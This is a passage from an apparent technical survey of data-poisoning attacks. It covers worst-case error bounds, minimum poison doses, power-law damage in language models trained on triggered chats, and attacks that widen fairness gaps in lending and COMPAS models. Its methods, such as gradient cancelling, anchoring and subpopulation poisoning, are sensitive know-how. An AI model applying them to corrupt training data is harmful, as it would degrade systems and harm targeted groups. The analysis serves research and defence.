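| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% | 0.54 | 2.39 |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% | 2.13 | 5.18 |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 2.55 | 10.65 |

The noise protected the images fairly well, removing between about half and three-quarters of their value for training, but it did not sabotage the model at any share in the table. An invisible change that ruins a model when every training image has it does little once a developer has a moderate supply of clean data. The clean images lack the noise pattern, so the network can fit them only by learning from the pictures themselves, and what it learns carries over to clean test images.

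Fowl and colleagues found that when half the training data was clean, adding the adversarially altered half lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.48% to 92.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.79% to 61.20% on ImageNet. When only a tenth of the data was clean, adding the altered images raised accuracy by about 3 points on both datasets.

How the altered images are spread across classes matters as much as how many there are. Yu and colleagues applied error-minimising noise to every image in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 10% of the training images. The network classified 2.4% of that class correctly and 94.6% of the others, which works out at a loss of about 9 percentage points in overall accuracy. Altering twice as many images at random lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, because every class still had clean examples.

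This matters for face recognition, where each person is a class. Huang and colleagues altered every training photograph of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. The trained network recognised those 50 in 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues later reduced the 16% to 8%. Someone whose unaltered photographs are already online could expect much less protection. Altering the 50 people's photographs did not prevent face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, because the network had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525. Verification failed only when Huang and colleagues altered the whole training set. Its score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then fell from 0.998 to 0.532.

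## How the damage grows with the amount of poison

Most of the experiments above tested only a few doses of poison, usually between 3% and 20% of the training set. A developer who fears that 0.1% of a training set is poisoned needs a rule that relates dose to damage. Kearns and Li proved in 1988 that, in the worst case, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the dose. In 2023, Lu and colleagues showed that an attacker needs a minimum dose to produce a particular bad model. It also follows from ordinary calculus that the harm from a small dose is proportional to the square of the dose. Each result holds under its own assumptions, but none reliably predicts measured losses.

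### The worst case

Kearns and Li worked with a model of tampering called malicious noise. Each training example is clean with probability 1 − b. With probability b, an attacker supplies it and may choose any content and any label, so b is the poison share. For some data, no training algorithm can then guarantee an error below

b / (1 − b)

This is the same number as the poison ratio. For a share of 3%, it is 3.09%.

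*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives the proof, which relies on making one input completely ambiguous. Suppose a mailbox holds 9,700 clean messages, and 300 of them are copies of one newsletter that the user wants to receive. The attacker adds 300 more copies labelled as spam, so the filter now has 300 copies with each label. It would have the same training set if the user considered the newsletter spam and the attacker had added 300 copies labelled as legitimate. No algorithm can tell these two situations apart, so any fixed answer is wrong in one of them and misclassifies 300 of the 9,700 clean messages, or 3.09%.

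A developer can also keep the error close to this limit by picking the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the correct rule is available, it gets every clean message right and misses at most the 300 poisoned ones. The rule with the fewest mistakes therefore makes no more than 300 in total, and at worst all of them are on clean messages. If no available rule fits the clean data perfectly, the same counting shows that the poison adds at most 3.09 points to the error of the best one. (This assumes enough training data for training error to match test error closely.)

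The limit is lower for a classifier that is allowed to answer at random. If it calls the newsletter spam half the time, it is wrong on half the copies in either situation, and its error is 1.55%. Researchers knew by 1999 that no algorithm could beat this figure, but their method needed more examples than there were possible inputs to get close to it. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gives an algorithm that reaches it with a reasonable amount of data. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states Kearns and Li's result in a form that also gives 1.55%, so readers may find two versions of the limit that differ by a factor of two.

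Attackers who can alter existing examples can do more damage than those who can only add new ones. According to Blanc, an attacker who changes any 3% of a clean dataset can force an error of 6% on a classifier with fixed answers, and 4.5% on a randomised one that has to work for any distribution of inputs. Relabelling a clean copy of the newsletter removes a correct example and adds a wrong one, so the change counts twice. In the digit experiments, replacing clean images did little more harm than adding poisoned ones, but the images to be replaced were picked at random.

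#### Why measured losses differ from the limit

At a poison ratio of 3%, the worst-case limit is an error of 3%. Linear classifiers that separated the digits 1 and 7 lost 2.4 points of accuracy at that ratio. Logistic regression on all ten digits lost 23 points, and a support vector machine on the Enron emails lost 32.

Accuracy can fall by more than the limit because real training doesn't minimise the number of mistakes. This is usually too hard for large models, and Lu and colleagues note that theorists have found strong computational barriers to robust learning even in very basic cases. Developers instead minimise loss functions that can let one distant poisoned example outweigh many clean ones, whereas each poisoned example counts only once in a count of mistakes. The upper limit given earlier for support vector machines is the clean loss plus the poison ratio times the worst possible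 loss. It becomes the limit from counting mistakes if the worst loss is 1, but on real data the worst loss can be much larger.

Limited models add to the problem, because a linear classifier has to fit poisoned and clean examples with the same few weights.

Losses can fall short of the limit because the proof uses data that suits the attacker. It requires a single input that makes up about 3% of everything the model will see. Photographs rarely repeat that often, and when a message does, a developer could label it by hand. Blanc shows that without such frequent inputs, the lower limit for randomised classifiers also applies to classifiers with fixed answers. Real data can also be much less vulnerable than the theory assumes, as with the pairs of digits whose classes lie far apart.

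### The minimum dose for a chosen model

The threshold that Lu and colleagues derived applies to an attacker who has already picked a bad model and wants training to produce exactly that one. Training can stay at the weights w only if the clean and poisoned gradients cancel there. With ε for the poison ratio, this means

clean gradient + ε × poison gradient = 0

where both gradients are averages over their examples. Each is a list of numbers, one per weight. Multiplying every number by the matching weight and adding up the results (taking the inner product with w) gives a single equation:

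w · clean gradient + ε × (w · poison gradient) = 0

In logistic regression, what an example contributes to these products depends only on its score t. The score is positive if the bad model agrees with the example's label, and it grows with the model's confidence. The contribution is

−t / (1 + e^t)

A bad model gets many clean examples wrong, so their scores are negative and their contributions positive. The poison has to supply a negative amount to cancel this, which requires examples that the bad model classifies as labelled. But because of the ceiling described earlier, no example can contribute less than −0.28, a value it reaches at a score of about 1.28, where the model gives the label a probability of 78%. The attacker therefore needs

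ε ≥ (w · clean gradient) / 0.28

If the right-hand side is zero or negative, any amount of poison will do.

In the earlier case of 100 positive clean examples at x = 1, holding the single weight at −0.5 took at least 112 poisoned examples. The formula gives the same result, since the product is 0.31 and dividing it by 0.28 (0.2785 before rounding) gives a minimum ratio of 112%. The table shows the same calculation for other targets.

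| Target weight | Probability given to the correct label | w · clean gradient | Minimum poison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 1.76 | 633% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.311 | 112% |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 0.0525 | 19% |
| −0.01 | 49.8% | 0.00502 | 1.8% |

All four models misclassify every clean example and differ only in their confidence, yet the minimum dose of poison varies by a factor of about 350.

Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor leaves its answers unchanged but lowers the minimum dose of poison towards zero. If the attacker can use inputs of any size, then in principle even a tiny dose can produce any set of wrong answers that a two-class logistic regression can give. The minimum therefore protects the developer only from bad models that are confident. Limiting the size of inputs gives more protection, because the attacker needs very large inputs to keep the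 weights that small.

#### Below the threshold

Experiments support the threshold as a prediction of how much poison an attack needs to reach a given target model. Lu and colleagues tested it on 200 points in two dimensions, with target models that got every point wrong. Their gradient-cancelling attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the poison ratio reached the target's threshold. On the full digit data, they fixed the ratio at 100% and aimed for models with thresholds above that. The gradients never cancelled, as the theory predicts.

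A poison ratio below the threshold can still lower accuracy substantially. For logistic regression on the digits, the target model was 70.87 points less accurate than the clean one and had a threshold of 115%. A poison ratio of 10% lowered accuracy by 63.83 points, or 90% of the loss the attacker was aiming for.

The 115% figure comes from the two-class formula. The guaranteed minimum for ten classes is about a quarter of that, roughly 29%, which is still almost three times the dose that caused most of the damage.

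Training stopped short of the target but still produced a bad model, as with the convolutional network at a 3% dose. A safe dose would have to be below the threshold of every model that loses more than a tolerable amount of accuracy. Lu and colleagues describe poisoning in terms of such a set of models but add, crediting a reviewer, that the calculation may not be feasible.

Restricting the poisoned images to valid pixel values mattered far more than staying below the threshold. With that restriction, a 10% dose of poison lowered accuracy by 26.77 points. Raising the dose to 100% lowered it by only about two more points, which left the model far from the attacker's target.

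### The square law

For a fully trained model and a small dose of poison, the harm grows with the square of the dose if the poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to the dose. Raising the dose from 1% to 2% would then roughly quadruple the harm. This is because training has brought the model to a minimum of the loss on clean data, where the slope is zero, so a small shift in the parameters raises that loss in proportion to the square of the shift.

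The least-squares line from earlier shows this exactly. The clean points lie at x = 1, y = 1 and the poisoned ones at x = 1, y = −1. With a poison share of b, the balance of pulls is

(1 − b)(1 − w) + b(−1 − w) = 0

so the slope w is 1 − 2b. The loss on a clean point is half the squared error, or 2b². A share of 1% moves the slope by 0.02 and raises the clean loss by 0.0002. A share of 10% moves it by 0.2 and raises the loss by 0.02. Ten times as much poison does a hundred times the harm.

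Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove the general version. Let g be the difference between the average poisoned and clean gradients at the clean model, H the curvature of the training loss there, and G the curvature of the loss on clean test data. For small b,

shift in parameters ≈ −b H⁻¹g

rise in clean loss ≈ ½ b² gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

The proof assumes that the losses are smooth, that the clean model is at a local minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, and that the attacker uses the same kind of poison at every dose.

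Each of these conditions can fail. Developers usually stop training a large language model before its loss reaches a minimum, and away from a minimum, a small change in the model's parameters changes the loss in proportion to the size of the change. Even at the minimum for the training data, the loss on new data changes this way, because the two minimums are not quite in the same place. An attacker may also recompute the poison for each dose. Kearns and Li's proof also uses a different clean dataset for each dose, which is one reason their limit grows in direct proportion to the dose.

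Accuracy is less directly tied to the dose than loss is, because it depends on which side of a boundary each example falls. A model that minimises the loss may not have the highest possible accuracy, so a small shift in the model can lower accuracy in proportion to the dose, or not at all. In the 2026 experiments by Costa and colleagues, quadrupling the dose from 5% to 20% multiplied the accuracy drop by about seven on breast-cancer data. Growth in proportion to the dose would have multiplied it by four, and growth with the square of the dose by 16. On Spambase, the same increase had almost no effect, because the smallest dose had already caused most of the damage.

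Gradient cancelling doesn't follow the square law either. Under that law, the accuracy drop would have grown 11 times when the dose rose from 3% to 10%, but it grew 2.8 times for logistic regression on the digits, 2.1 times for the convolutional network, and only 1.2 times for ResNet-18 on colour photographs. These are large doses of strong poison, and the models had already lost between 9 and 23 points at 3%. The experiments don't refute the law for small doses, but they show that 3% can be well outside its range.

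### A power law in language models

Halder and colleagues took up the question because their own measurements of language models didn't fit the square law. They trained models similar to OLMo, an open family of language models, on English web text. For each dose they trained a poisoned model and a clean one of the same design on the same schedule, and compared their perplexity on clean text:

relative increase = poisoned perplexity / clean perplexity − 1

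If the clean model's perplexity is 20 and the poisoned model's is 22, the increase is 10%.

The poison consisted of short chats in which the user's message contained a trigger, one unusual character repeated ten times. The reply was either random text or a French translation of part of an English document. The researchers inserted these chats at random positions among the clean documents until they reached a set number of tokens, so they measured doses as shares of tokens. They used larger doses than studies of backdoors do because they wanted to measure general damage.

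The models had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. Most trained on between 8.7 and 16.5 billion tokens. The largest trained on 39.9 billion, about twice what the researchers' stated formula gives for a model of its size. This makes it harder to separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

Over the doses tested, the increase in perplexity followed a power law,

relative increase ≈ C × b^a

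with an exponent a that was usually not a whole number. No single exponent describes the results, because a changed during training and differed between models. In the smaller models it started at about 1 and fell towards 0, so that late in training a small dose did almost as much harm as a large one. In the larger models it also started near 1, but then rose. At the end of the planned training, both the exponent and the constant C were higher for larger models.

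These results come from one kind of poison, in which every poisoned chat contained the trigger. A model could learn to produce gibberish or French only after the trigger and still handle ordinary text mostly as before. Damage from poison that looks like ordinary text might grow differently as the amount of poison increases.

#### The proposed explanation

Halder and colleagues trace the unusual exponents to nearly flat directions in the loss. Training moves a model quickly along steep directions and slowly along flat ones. For a direction with curvature λ, a steady pull of size 1 has moved the parameters by

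(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

after a training time T. In a steep direction this soon settles at 1/λ. In a very flat one it is still close to T, far short of its final value. Stopping at time T therefore works like a cut-off that hides the flattest directions.

The loss changes little along a flat direction, so even a weak effect from the poison can move the model a long way, given enough time. More of these directions start to matter as training continues. The poison's influence grows, while the part of the clean data that the model hasn't yet learned shrinks. The researchers assume that many directions are very flat and that flatness has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the share of directions flatter than a given level falls only as a power of that level. They estimated the power at about 0.33 in a model with 168 million parameters, so a cutoff ten times flatter reduces the share by only about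 half.

Their formula for the harm contains several terms proportional to the dose and one proportional to its square. The proportional terms reflect the slope of the clean loss where training stops. For larger models, they compare each dose at the training time when both kinds of term are equally important, which is later for smaller doses. This gives an exponent between 1 and 2. With the neutral values they suggest for the theory's other quantities, a power of 0.33 implies an exponent of about 1.14.

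But the experiments compared different doses at the same training time. At any one time, a term proportional to b plus a term proportional to b² gives an exponent between 1 and 2, as long as both terms are positive. This could explain the larger models' exponents without a true power law, but not exponents below 1, such as those of the smaller models. For these, the theory again relies on a different training time for each dose. Alternatively, the larger doses may have been too large for the approximation, and their harm had begun to level off.

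Halder and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic around a late stage of training, and treat the optimiser's scaling of each parameter as fixed from then on. They also assume that the poison and the unlearned part of the clean data spread over the flat directions according to power laws, and that their runs lasted about as long as the special time in the theory. Several of these assumptions have no experimental support yet, and the researchers present their account as a plausible mechanism that other explanations could still replace.

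### What the exponent implies for small doses

The exponent matters most to a developer who wants to know about doses much smaller than those in the experiments. When the dose falls tenfold, the harm falls by a factor of 10^a. That is about 3 for an exponent of 0.5, 10 for an exponent of 1, and 100 for an exponent of 2. Suppose a 3% dose raises perplexity by 10%:

| Exponent | Increase at 3% | Increase at 0.3% | Increase at 0.03% |
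|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

All three curves meet at a dose of 3%, but at 0.03% the highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of 1,000. The exponent drifted during training in these experiments, so it is a poor basis for predictions at such low doses.

The exponent can also change with the dose. Suppose the harm is b + b²/0.03, where b is the poisoned share of the training data, so that the proportional and squared terms are equal at a share of 3%. Between shares of 1% and 10%, the harm would grow 32.5 times, which gives a fitted exponent of 1.5. Extrapolating from that fit to 0.01% would put the harm at about an eighth of its true value, because at such small doses the squared term is negligible and the harm is almost proportional to the share.

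Halder and colleagues found another reason for caution in a simplified regression problem that they could solve exactly. It has many separate parameters, each learned from its own examples, and the training procedure clips extreme values at a level tuned to the dose. With plenty of data, every parameter has many clean examples to dilute the poison. With little data, a parameter may have only one or two examples, and a single poisoned one can dominate its estimate. Lowering the dose makes this happen less often but doesn't reduce the error when it does. For one setting of the heavy tail, the exponent was 1 with plenty of data and 0.5 with little, and simulations agreed with both values.

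The same change could happen in a language model once the dose is small compared with the effective number of parameters per training example. The harm would then fall more slowly than the measured curve suggests. At small doses, the fitted curves were more stable for the larger models, which the researchers think may have fewer effective parameters per example. They say small doses need further experiments. Until then, a curve measured at a few percent is no evidence that a dose of 0.01% is harmless to ordinary performance. The curve also doesn't apply to backdoors, where the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share.

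## Unequal errors and decisions between groups

Overall accuracy can hide harm to one group, so researchers also compare groups directly. The same model can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another.

### Measuring the difference

The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women, the parity gap is 10 points, whoever deserved a loan. The equal-opportunity gap counts only the people who did deserve one. It is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates, where the true-positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model approves. (Bias in text that a language model writes needs other measures, because there is no approval to count.)

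Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A are qualified, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. The table compares two models.

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Parity gap | Qualified approved, A | Qualified approved, B | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves exactly the qualified | 600 | 300 | 30 points | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Approves the best 450 in each group | 450 | 450 | 0 points | 75% | 100% | 25 points |

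The first model makes no errors but has a large parity gap. The second has no parity gap, but it rejects 150 qualified applicants from group A and approves 150 unqualified ones from group B.

Many studies use a stricter measure, the equalised-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences between groups in true-positive rate and in false-positive rate (the share of unqualified people approved). The abbreviation "EOD" means the equal-opportunity gap in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020), but the equalised-odds gap in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025).

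Regulators sometimes compare groups' approval rates by ratio instead of difference. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, under which the disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's.

### A loan example

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. A model ranks the applicants in each group correctly and approves each group at the rate in that group's training labels. With clean labels, it approves the 500 qualified applicants in each group.

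An attacker now relabels 100 of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, which poisons 5% of the 2,000 examples. This leaves 40% of group B's labels favourable, so the model approves 400 of the group's members. The parity gap is 10 points. Accuracy falls by 5 points because the model wrongly rejects 100 of the 2,000 applicants. The equal-opportunity gap is 20 points because those 100 are a fifth of group B's 500 qualified applicants. The ratio of approval rates is 0.8, the limit under the four-fifths rule.

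With b for the poison share and g for the group's share of the data, the general result is

parity gap = b / g

accuracy drop = b

The formula assumes that the groups start with equal approval rates, and it holds until the attacker runs out of qualified applicants to relabel.

| Group's share of the data | Poison share | Labels flipped out of 2,000 | Parity gap | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
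| 50% | 5% | 100 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 25% | 2.5% | 50 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 1% | 20 | 10 points | 1 point |

Harming a smaller group takes less poisoned data, and the harm is harder to see in overall accuracy. A developer could easily attribute a one-point drop to chance.

The attacker can also hide the change from a lender who watches the total number of loans. Relabelling 50 qualified applicants in group B and 50 unqualified ones in group A moves the approval rates to 45% in group B and 55% in group A. The parity gap is still 10 points and accuracy still falls by 5 points, but the lender approves 1,000 people, as before.

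All of this assumes a test set with correct labels. Suppose instead that the developer takes the test labels from the same tampered source, where the attacker relabelled the 100 lowest-ranked qualified applicants in group B. The model then matches every test label, so its measured accuracy is 100% and its measured equal-opportunity gap is zero. The parity gap is still 10 points because it doesn't use labels, but the developer can't tell from it whether the attacker caused the difference or the groups really differ.

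### Classifiers that follow the majority

Every false label in the loan model changes a decision, but this isn't true of many classifiers. If a classifier predicts the most common label among similar people, and group B's 500 qualified applicants all look alike, it still approves all 500 after 100 flips because 400 of them have the right label. The parity gap and accuracy stay the same until the attacker flips more than half of these applicants' labels, or just over 12.5% of the whole dataset. The classifier then rejects all 500, which creates a parity gap of 50 points and lowers accuracy by 25 points.

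An attacker does better if the applicants fall into smaller clusters. Suppose the 500 applicants form ten clusters of 50 similar people. Flipping 26 labels in each of three clusters takes 78 flips, or 3.9% of the data, and the classifier then rejects all 150 people in those clusters. The parity gap is 15 points, more than the loan model would have had. Spreading the same 78 flips evenly over the ten clusters would not have changed any decisions.

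### Attacks on one subpopulation

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested attacks in which the attacker wants a high error rate in one subpopulation and no change elsewhere. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between indiscriminate and targeted ones, because the attacker aims at a distribution of inputs, including unseen ones, rather than a list of known examples.

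Their attacker doesn't know the model's parameters or its training examples, but has similar data from the same source. The attacker can define the subpopulation by features, such as a combination of education, race and gender, or train a substitute network and look for clusters of examples that the network represents in similar ways. The attacker then takes examples of the chosen subpopulation, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data.

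The table shows how much the error rate rose in the most affected subpopulations. Adult is a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. UTKFace is a set of face photographs, used here to predict gender. The dose is the number of poisoned examples for each clean example of the subpopulation.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Worst-hit subpopulations counted | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
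|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.7% | 10 | 10.3 points | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Adult | 83.7% | 5 | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| Adult | 83.7% | 1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 25.0 |
| UTKFace | 84.6% | 10 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| UTKFace | 84.6% | 5 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| UTKFace | 84.6% | 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

At a dose of 0.5, errors rose even though clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones two to one. If the model strictly followed the majority label, this dose would not harm a subpopulation whose members all have the same label. Real subpopulations usually contain both labels, so the attacker has a smaller majority to overturn.

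The figures for single subpopulations are unreliable. On Adult, doubling the dose from 1 to 2 nearly halved the damage in the worst-hit subpopulation, and it's hard to see why more poison would do less damage. Jagielski and colleagues kept only Adult subpopulations with between 10 and 100 data points, and picking the worst result from many small groups tends to select groups that did badly by chance. The constant 40% on UTKFace could be as few as two people out of five.

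In their most striking image result, 126 poisoned images, or 0.5% of a training set of 25,000, produced a 74% error rate in one subpopulation of CIFAR-10 while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. This too is a selected case, and comparing different ways of forming clusters is more informative. Errors in the five worst-hit clusters rose by 18.7 points when the attacker grouped CIFAR-10 images by their raw pixels, and by 32.7 points when the attacker grouped them by the substitute network's deepest layer. This fits the majority account, in which the attacker has to outweigh the examples that the model represents as similar.

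Some groups are much easier to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that susceptibility varies widely between subpopulations of the Adult dataset, even under stronger attacks that change both features and labels. A low average effect across a dataset therefore doesn't show that any particular group in it is safe. Filtering may not help much. Jagielski and colleagues tested several defences, including Sever, and found clear limits. They also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can protect a model that decides from local evidence, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

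### Attacks on decisions between groups

To widen the parity gap, an attacker must make the model reject more people from one group, approve more from the other, or both. Raising one group's error rate may not widen the gap, because undeserved approvals can offset undeserved rejections.

Solans and colleagues designed an attack that optimises poisoned records step by step, adjusting them to make the model reject more of the disadvantaged group and approve more of the advantaged one, whatever their true labels. They tested it on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, using a model that predicts whether someone will be rearrested within two years.

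The poison made decisions more unequal and had a modest effect on accuracy. An ordinary accuracy attack affected fairness much less. Poison built on a substitute model could also widen the gap, but above a dose of about 20% the results became erratic and accuracy fell sharply enough for a developer to notice. Poison built for logistic regression transferred well to support vector machines and naive Bayes (a classifier that treats features as independent) and less well to decision trees. Solans and colleagues present these results as charts, so exact gaps are not available.

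Mehrabi and colleagues also published charts for three datasets, with gender as the group: COMPAS; German Credit, which covers good and bad credit risks; and Drug Consumption, used to predict whether someone has ever taken cocaine. In their anchoring attack, the attacker picks, for example, a woman with a favourable label and adds copies of her record with an unfavourable one. For men, the attacker does the reverse. This applies the majority attack in opposite directions for the two groups. Their other attack uses gradients to increase the covariance between a person's group and the model's score. For comparison, they ran one of the accuracy attacks that Koh and colleagues had used against outlier filters, which was very effective at lowering accuracy but poor at making the model less fair.

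#### Results with numbers

In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) published figures from before and after poisoning. They trained support vector machines under a fairness constraint, which caps the gap between Black and white defendants in the training data at a set limit. The attacker added 211 records to 2,111 clean ones from COMPAS, a poison ratio of 10%. In the "selection" attack, the attacker chooses real records and adds them unchanged, while in the "altered features" attack, the attacker can also flip one yes-or-no feature in each record. The table shows attacks aimed only at fairness, with gaps measured on test data.

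| Gap constrained | Limit in training | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | 12 points | Selection | 95.0% | 85.3% | 10.8 points | 12.6 |
| Equalised odds | 12 points | Altered features | 95.0% | 90.8% | 10.8 | 19.5 |
| Equalised odds | 5 points | Selection | 94.8% | 80.2% | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Parity | 12 points | Altered features | 88.7% | 88.3% | 17.5 | 24.6 |
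| Parity | 5 points | Altered features | 76.8% | 79.1% | 9.5 | 15.9 |

In the last two rows, the parity gap grew by 6 or 7 points while accuracy barely changed or rose. This can't happen under the loan formula, which assumes a model that starts with no errors. Here the parity constraint had already caused some errors, and poison that weakened the constraint's effect probably removed a few of them.

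With the 12-point limit on equalised odds, a selection attack aimed only at accuracy lowered accuracy to 81.1%. It also narrowed the gap between the groups from 10.8 to 8.3 points, rather than widening it, because the poisoned model performed poorly for both.

Accuracy also fell at lower poison ratios than fairness did. Under a 7-point limit, a selection attack aimed mainly at accuracy lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 88.2% at a 2.5% poison ratio and left the gap at 8.6 points. At a 15% ratio, accuracy was 79.9% and the gap was 13.4 points.

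#### A stronger attack in 2025

Chan and Tong tried to make decisions as unequal as possible while preserving accuracy, so that a developer who doesn't monitor the groups wouldn't notice. Decisions are most unequal when a model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. They prove that an unlimited amount of the right kind of poisoned data always produces such a model for naive Bayes.

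Their attacker trains a substitute model and looks for people whose predicted outcome doesn't match their group, such as a member of the disadvantaged group whom the model approves. The attacker adds copies of these records with the label that does match, in this case a denial, then retrains the substitute and repeats the process. From 100 candidate sets of poisoned records, the attacker keeps the one with the best balance between inequality and accuracy.

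The table gives results with gender as the group and a poison ratio of 100%, which means half of the training data is poisoned. All figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model | German Credit, accuracy drop | Rise in parity gap | Drug, accuracy drop | Rise in parity gap | COMPAS, accuracy drop | Rise in parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 41.0 | 27.3 | 40.5 | 77.6 | 41.9 | 77.6 |
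| Logistic regression | 23.5 | 78.2 | 24.4 | 78.7 | 28.1 | 76.8 |
| Decision tree | 21.5 | 63.7 | 20.5 | 57.5 | 30.6 | 77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 18.5 | 15.2 | 24.9 | 67.2 | 4.4 | 11.4 |

The attack clearly widens the gap, but it also lowers accuracy. Eleven of the twelve models lost at least 18 points, which any developer with a clean test set would notice. The attack's two aims, widening the gap and preserving accuracy, conflict on these datasets because gender is a weak predictor of the outcome. The group sizes that Chan and Tong list imply that a model deciding only by gender would be right about 51% of the time on COMPAS and 59% on the drug data.

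Those percentages also cast doubt on some of the accuracy figures. If the poisoned naive Bayes model decided COMPAS cases by gender, its 41.9-point drop implies an accuracy of about 93% before poisoning, but logistic regression normally gets only about two-thirds of these cases right. The poisoned model may have done far worse than deciding by gender would, or the reported drop may be wrong. The published table gives only changes in accuracy, so readers can't tell which.

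The older anchoring attack was often stealthier than the 2025 attack, in that it widened the parity gap more for each point of accuracy lost. Against logistic regression on COMPAS, its fairness-oriented version widened the gap by 60.8 points and lowered accuracy by 13.4 points, a ratio of 4.5, compared with 2.7 for the 2025 attack. Anchoring also had the higher ratio on German Credit, but a slightly lower one on the drug data. The main advance of the 2025 attack was that it works on more kinds of model. Anchoring hardly worked on decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, where it changed the parity gap by between −8.3 and +4.4 points.

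### Do fairness constraints make poisoning easier?

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that a model trained to treat groups equally is easier to poison than an ordinary one. An equalised-odds constraint compares the groups twice, once among people with favourable labels and once among people with unfavourable ones. This gives a small set of people in either comparison as much weight as a large one, so an attacker can concentrate on the smallest set.

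In the COMPAS experiment, the smallest subgroup was Black defendants with favourable labels, who made up 7.2% of the 2,111 clean records, or about 152 people. A 10% poison ratio adds 211 records. Suppose all of them are added to this subgroup but have features typical of people with unfavourable outcomes. A model without a fairness constraint can fit the clean records and misclassify the 211 poisoned ones. Its true-positive rate for Black defendants in the training data is then 152 out of 363, or 42%, against nearly 100% for white defendants. A model with a fairness constraint that rules out this gap must either fit the poisoned records or misclassify enough white defendants with favourable labels to lower their rate to 42% too, which adds about 390 errors.

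The experimental results are consistent with this account. Most of the poisoned records went into the smallest set. Ordinary models fitted almost none of the poisoned records, while constrained models fitted about 20% of them at a 10% poisoning ratio and almost 40% at a 20% ratio. At the higher ratio, the accuracy of constrained models approached that of always giving the most common answer, which is about 61% on the clean data.

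The table shows the equalised-odds gap, in points, on test data at a 10% poison ratio, with the standard deviation over 100 runs. Lower limits mean stricter constraints.

| Training data | No constraint | 10-point limit | 1-point limit | No gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21 ± 7 | 11 ± 6 | 6 ± 4 | 7 ± 4 |
| Random label flips | 23 ± 7 | 9 ± 4 | 7 ± 4 | 10 ± 6 |
| Selected records, attack on accuracy | 26 ± 8 | 19 ± 7 | 30 ± 7 | 27 ± 8 |
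| Selected records, attack on accuracy and fairness | not reported | 29 ± 6 | 37 ± 9 | 53 ± 5 |

With the strictest constraint, the gap was 7 points on clean data and 53 under the strongest selection attack. Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can make a constrained model more discriminatory than an unconstrained one. However, they compare the two models under different poison, because the table has no figure for an unconstrained model under the stronger attack. In the third row, where all four models faced an attack on accuracy alone, the models with stricter constraints were only about as unequal as the one with no constraint.

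#### The case for constraints

Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl reached a more favourable conclusion, which Chang and colleagues discuss. They showed that an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the best possible classifier from biased training data. In the loan example, suppose an attacker relabels a random 300 of group B's 500 qualified applicants. A classifier that follows the majority now rejects all 500, because rejecting them produces 200 training errors and approving them would produce 300. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejects them must also reject group A's 500 qualified applicants, which raises the total to 700 errors. Approving the qualified applicants in both groups produces only 300, so the trained classifier correctly approves them.

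The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of tampering. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data and bias that affects everyone in the group equally, while Chang and colleagues study an attacker who chooses which records to add. A fairness constraint may correct for careless or prejudiced labelling and still give a deliberate attacker a way to corrupt the model.

The effect of stricter fairness limits may also depend on the type of constraint. Van and colleagues found that selection attacks aimed at fairness widened the gap by 1.8 points under an equalised-odds limit of 12 points, and by 10.3 points under a limit of 5. This supports the claim that stricter limits make models more vulnerable. With parity constraints, they found smaller gaps under stricter limits and concluded that strict models were less vulnerable, but those models also had smaller gaps before the attack.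 In the altered-features attack, the gap grew by 5.0 to 7.6 points across the four limits with no clear trend, so strictness seems to have made little difference for parity.

#### How the data preparation helped the attacker

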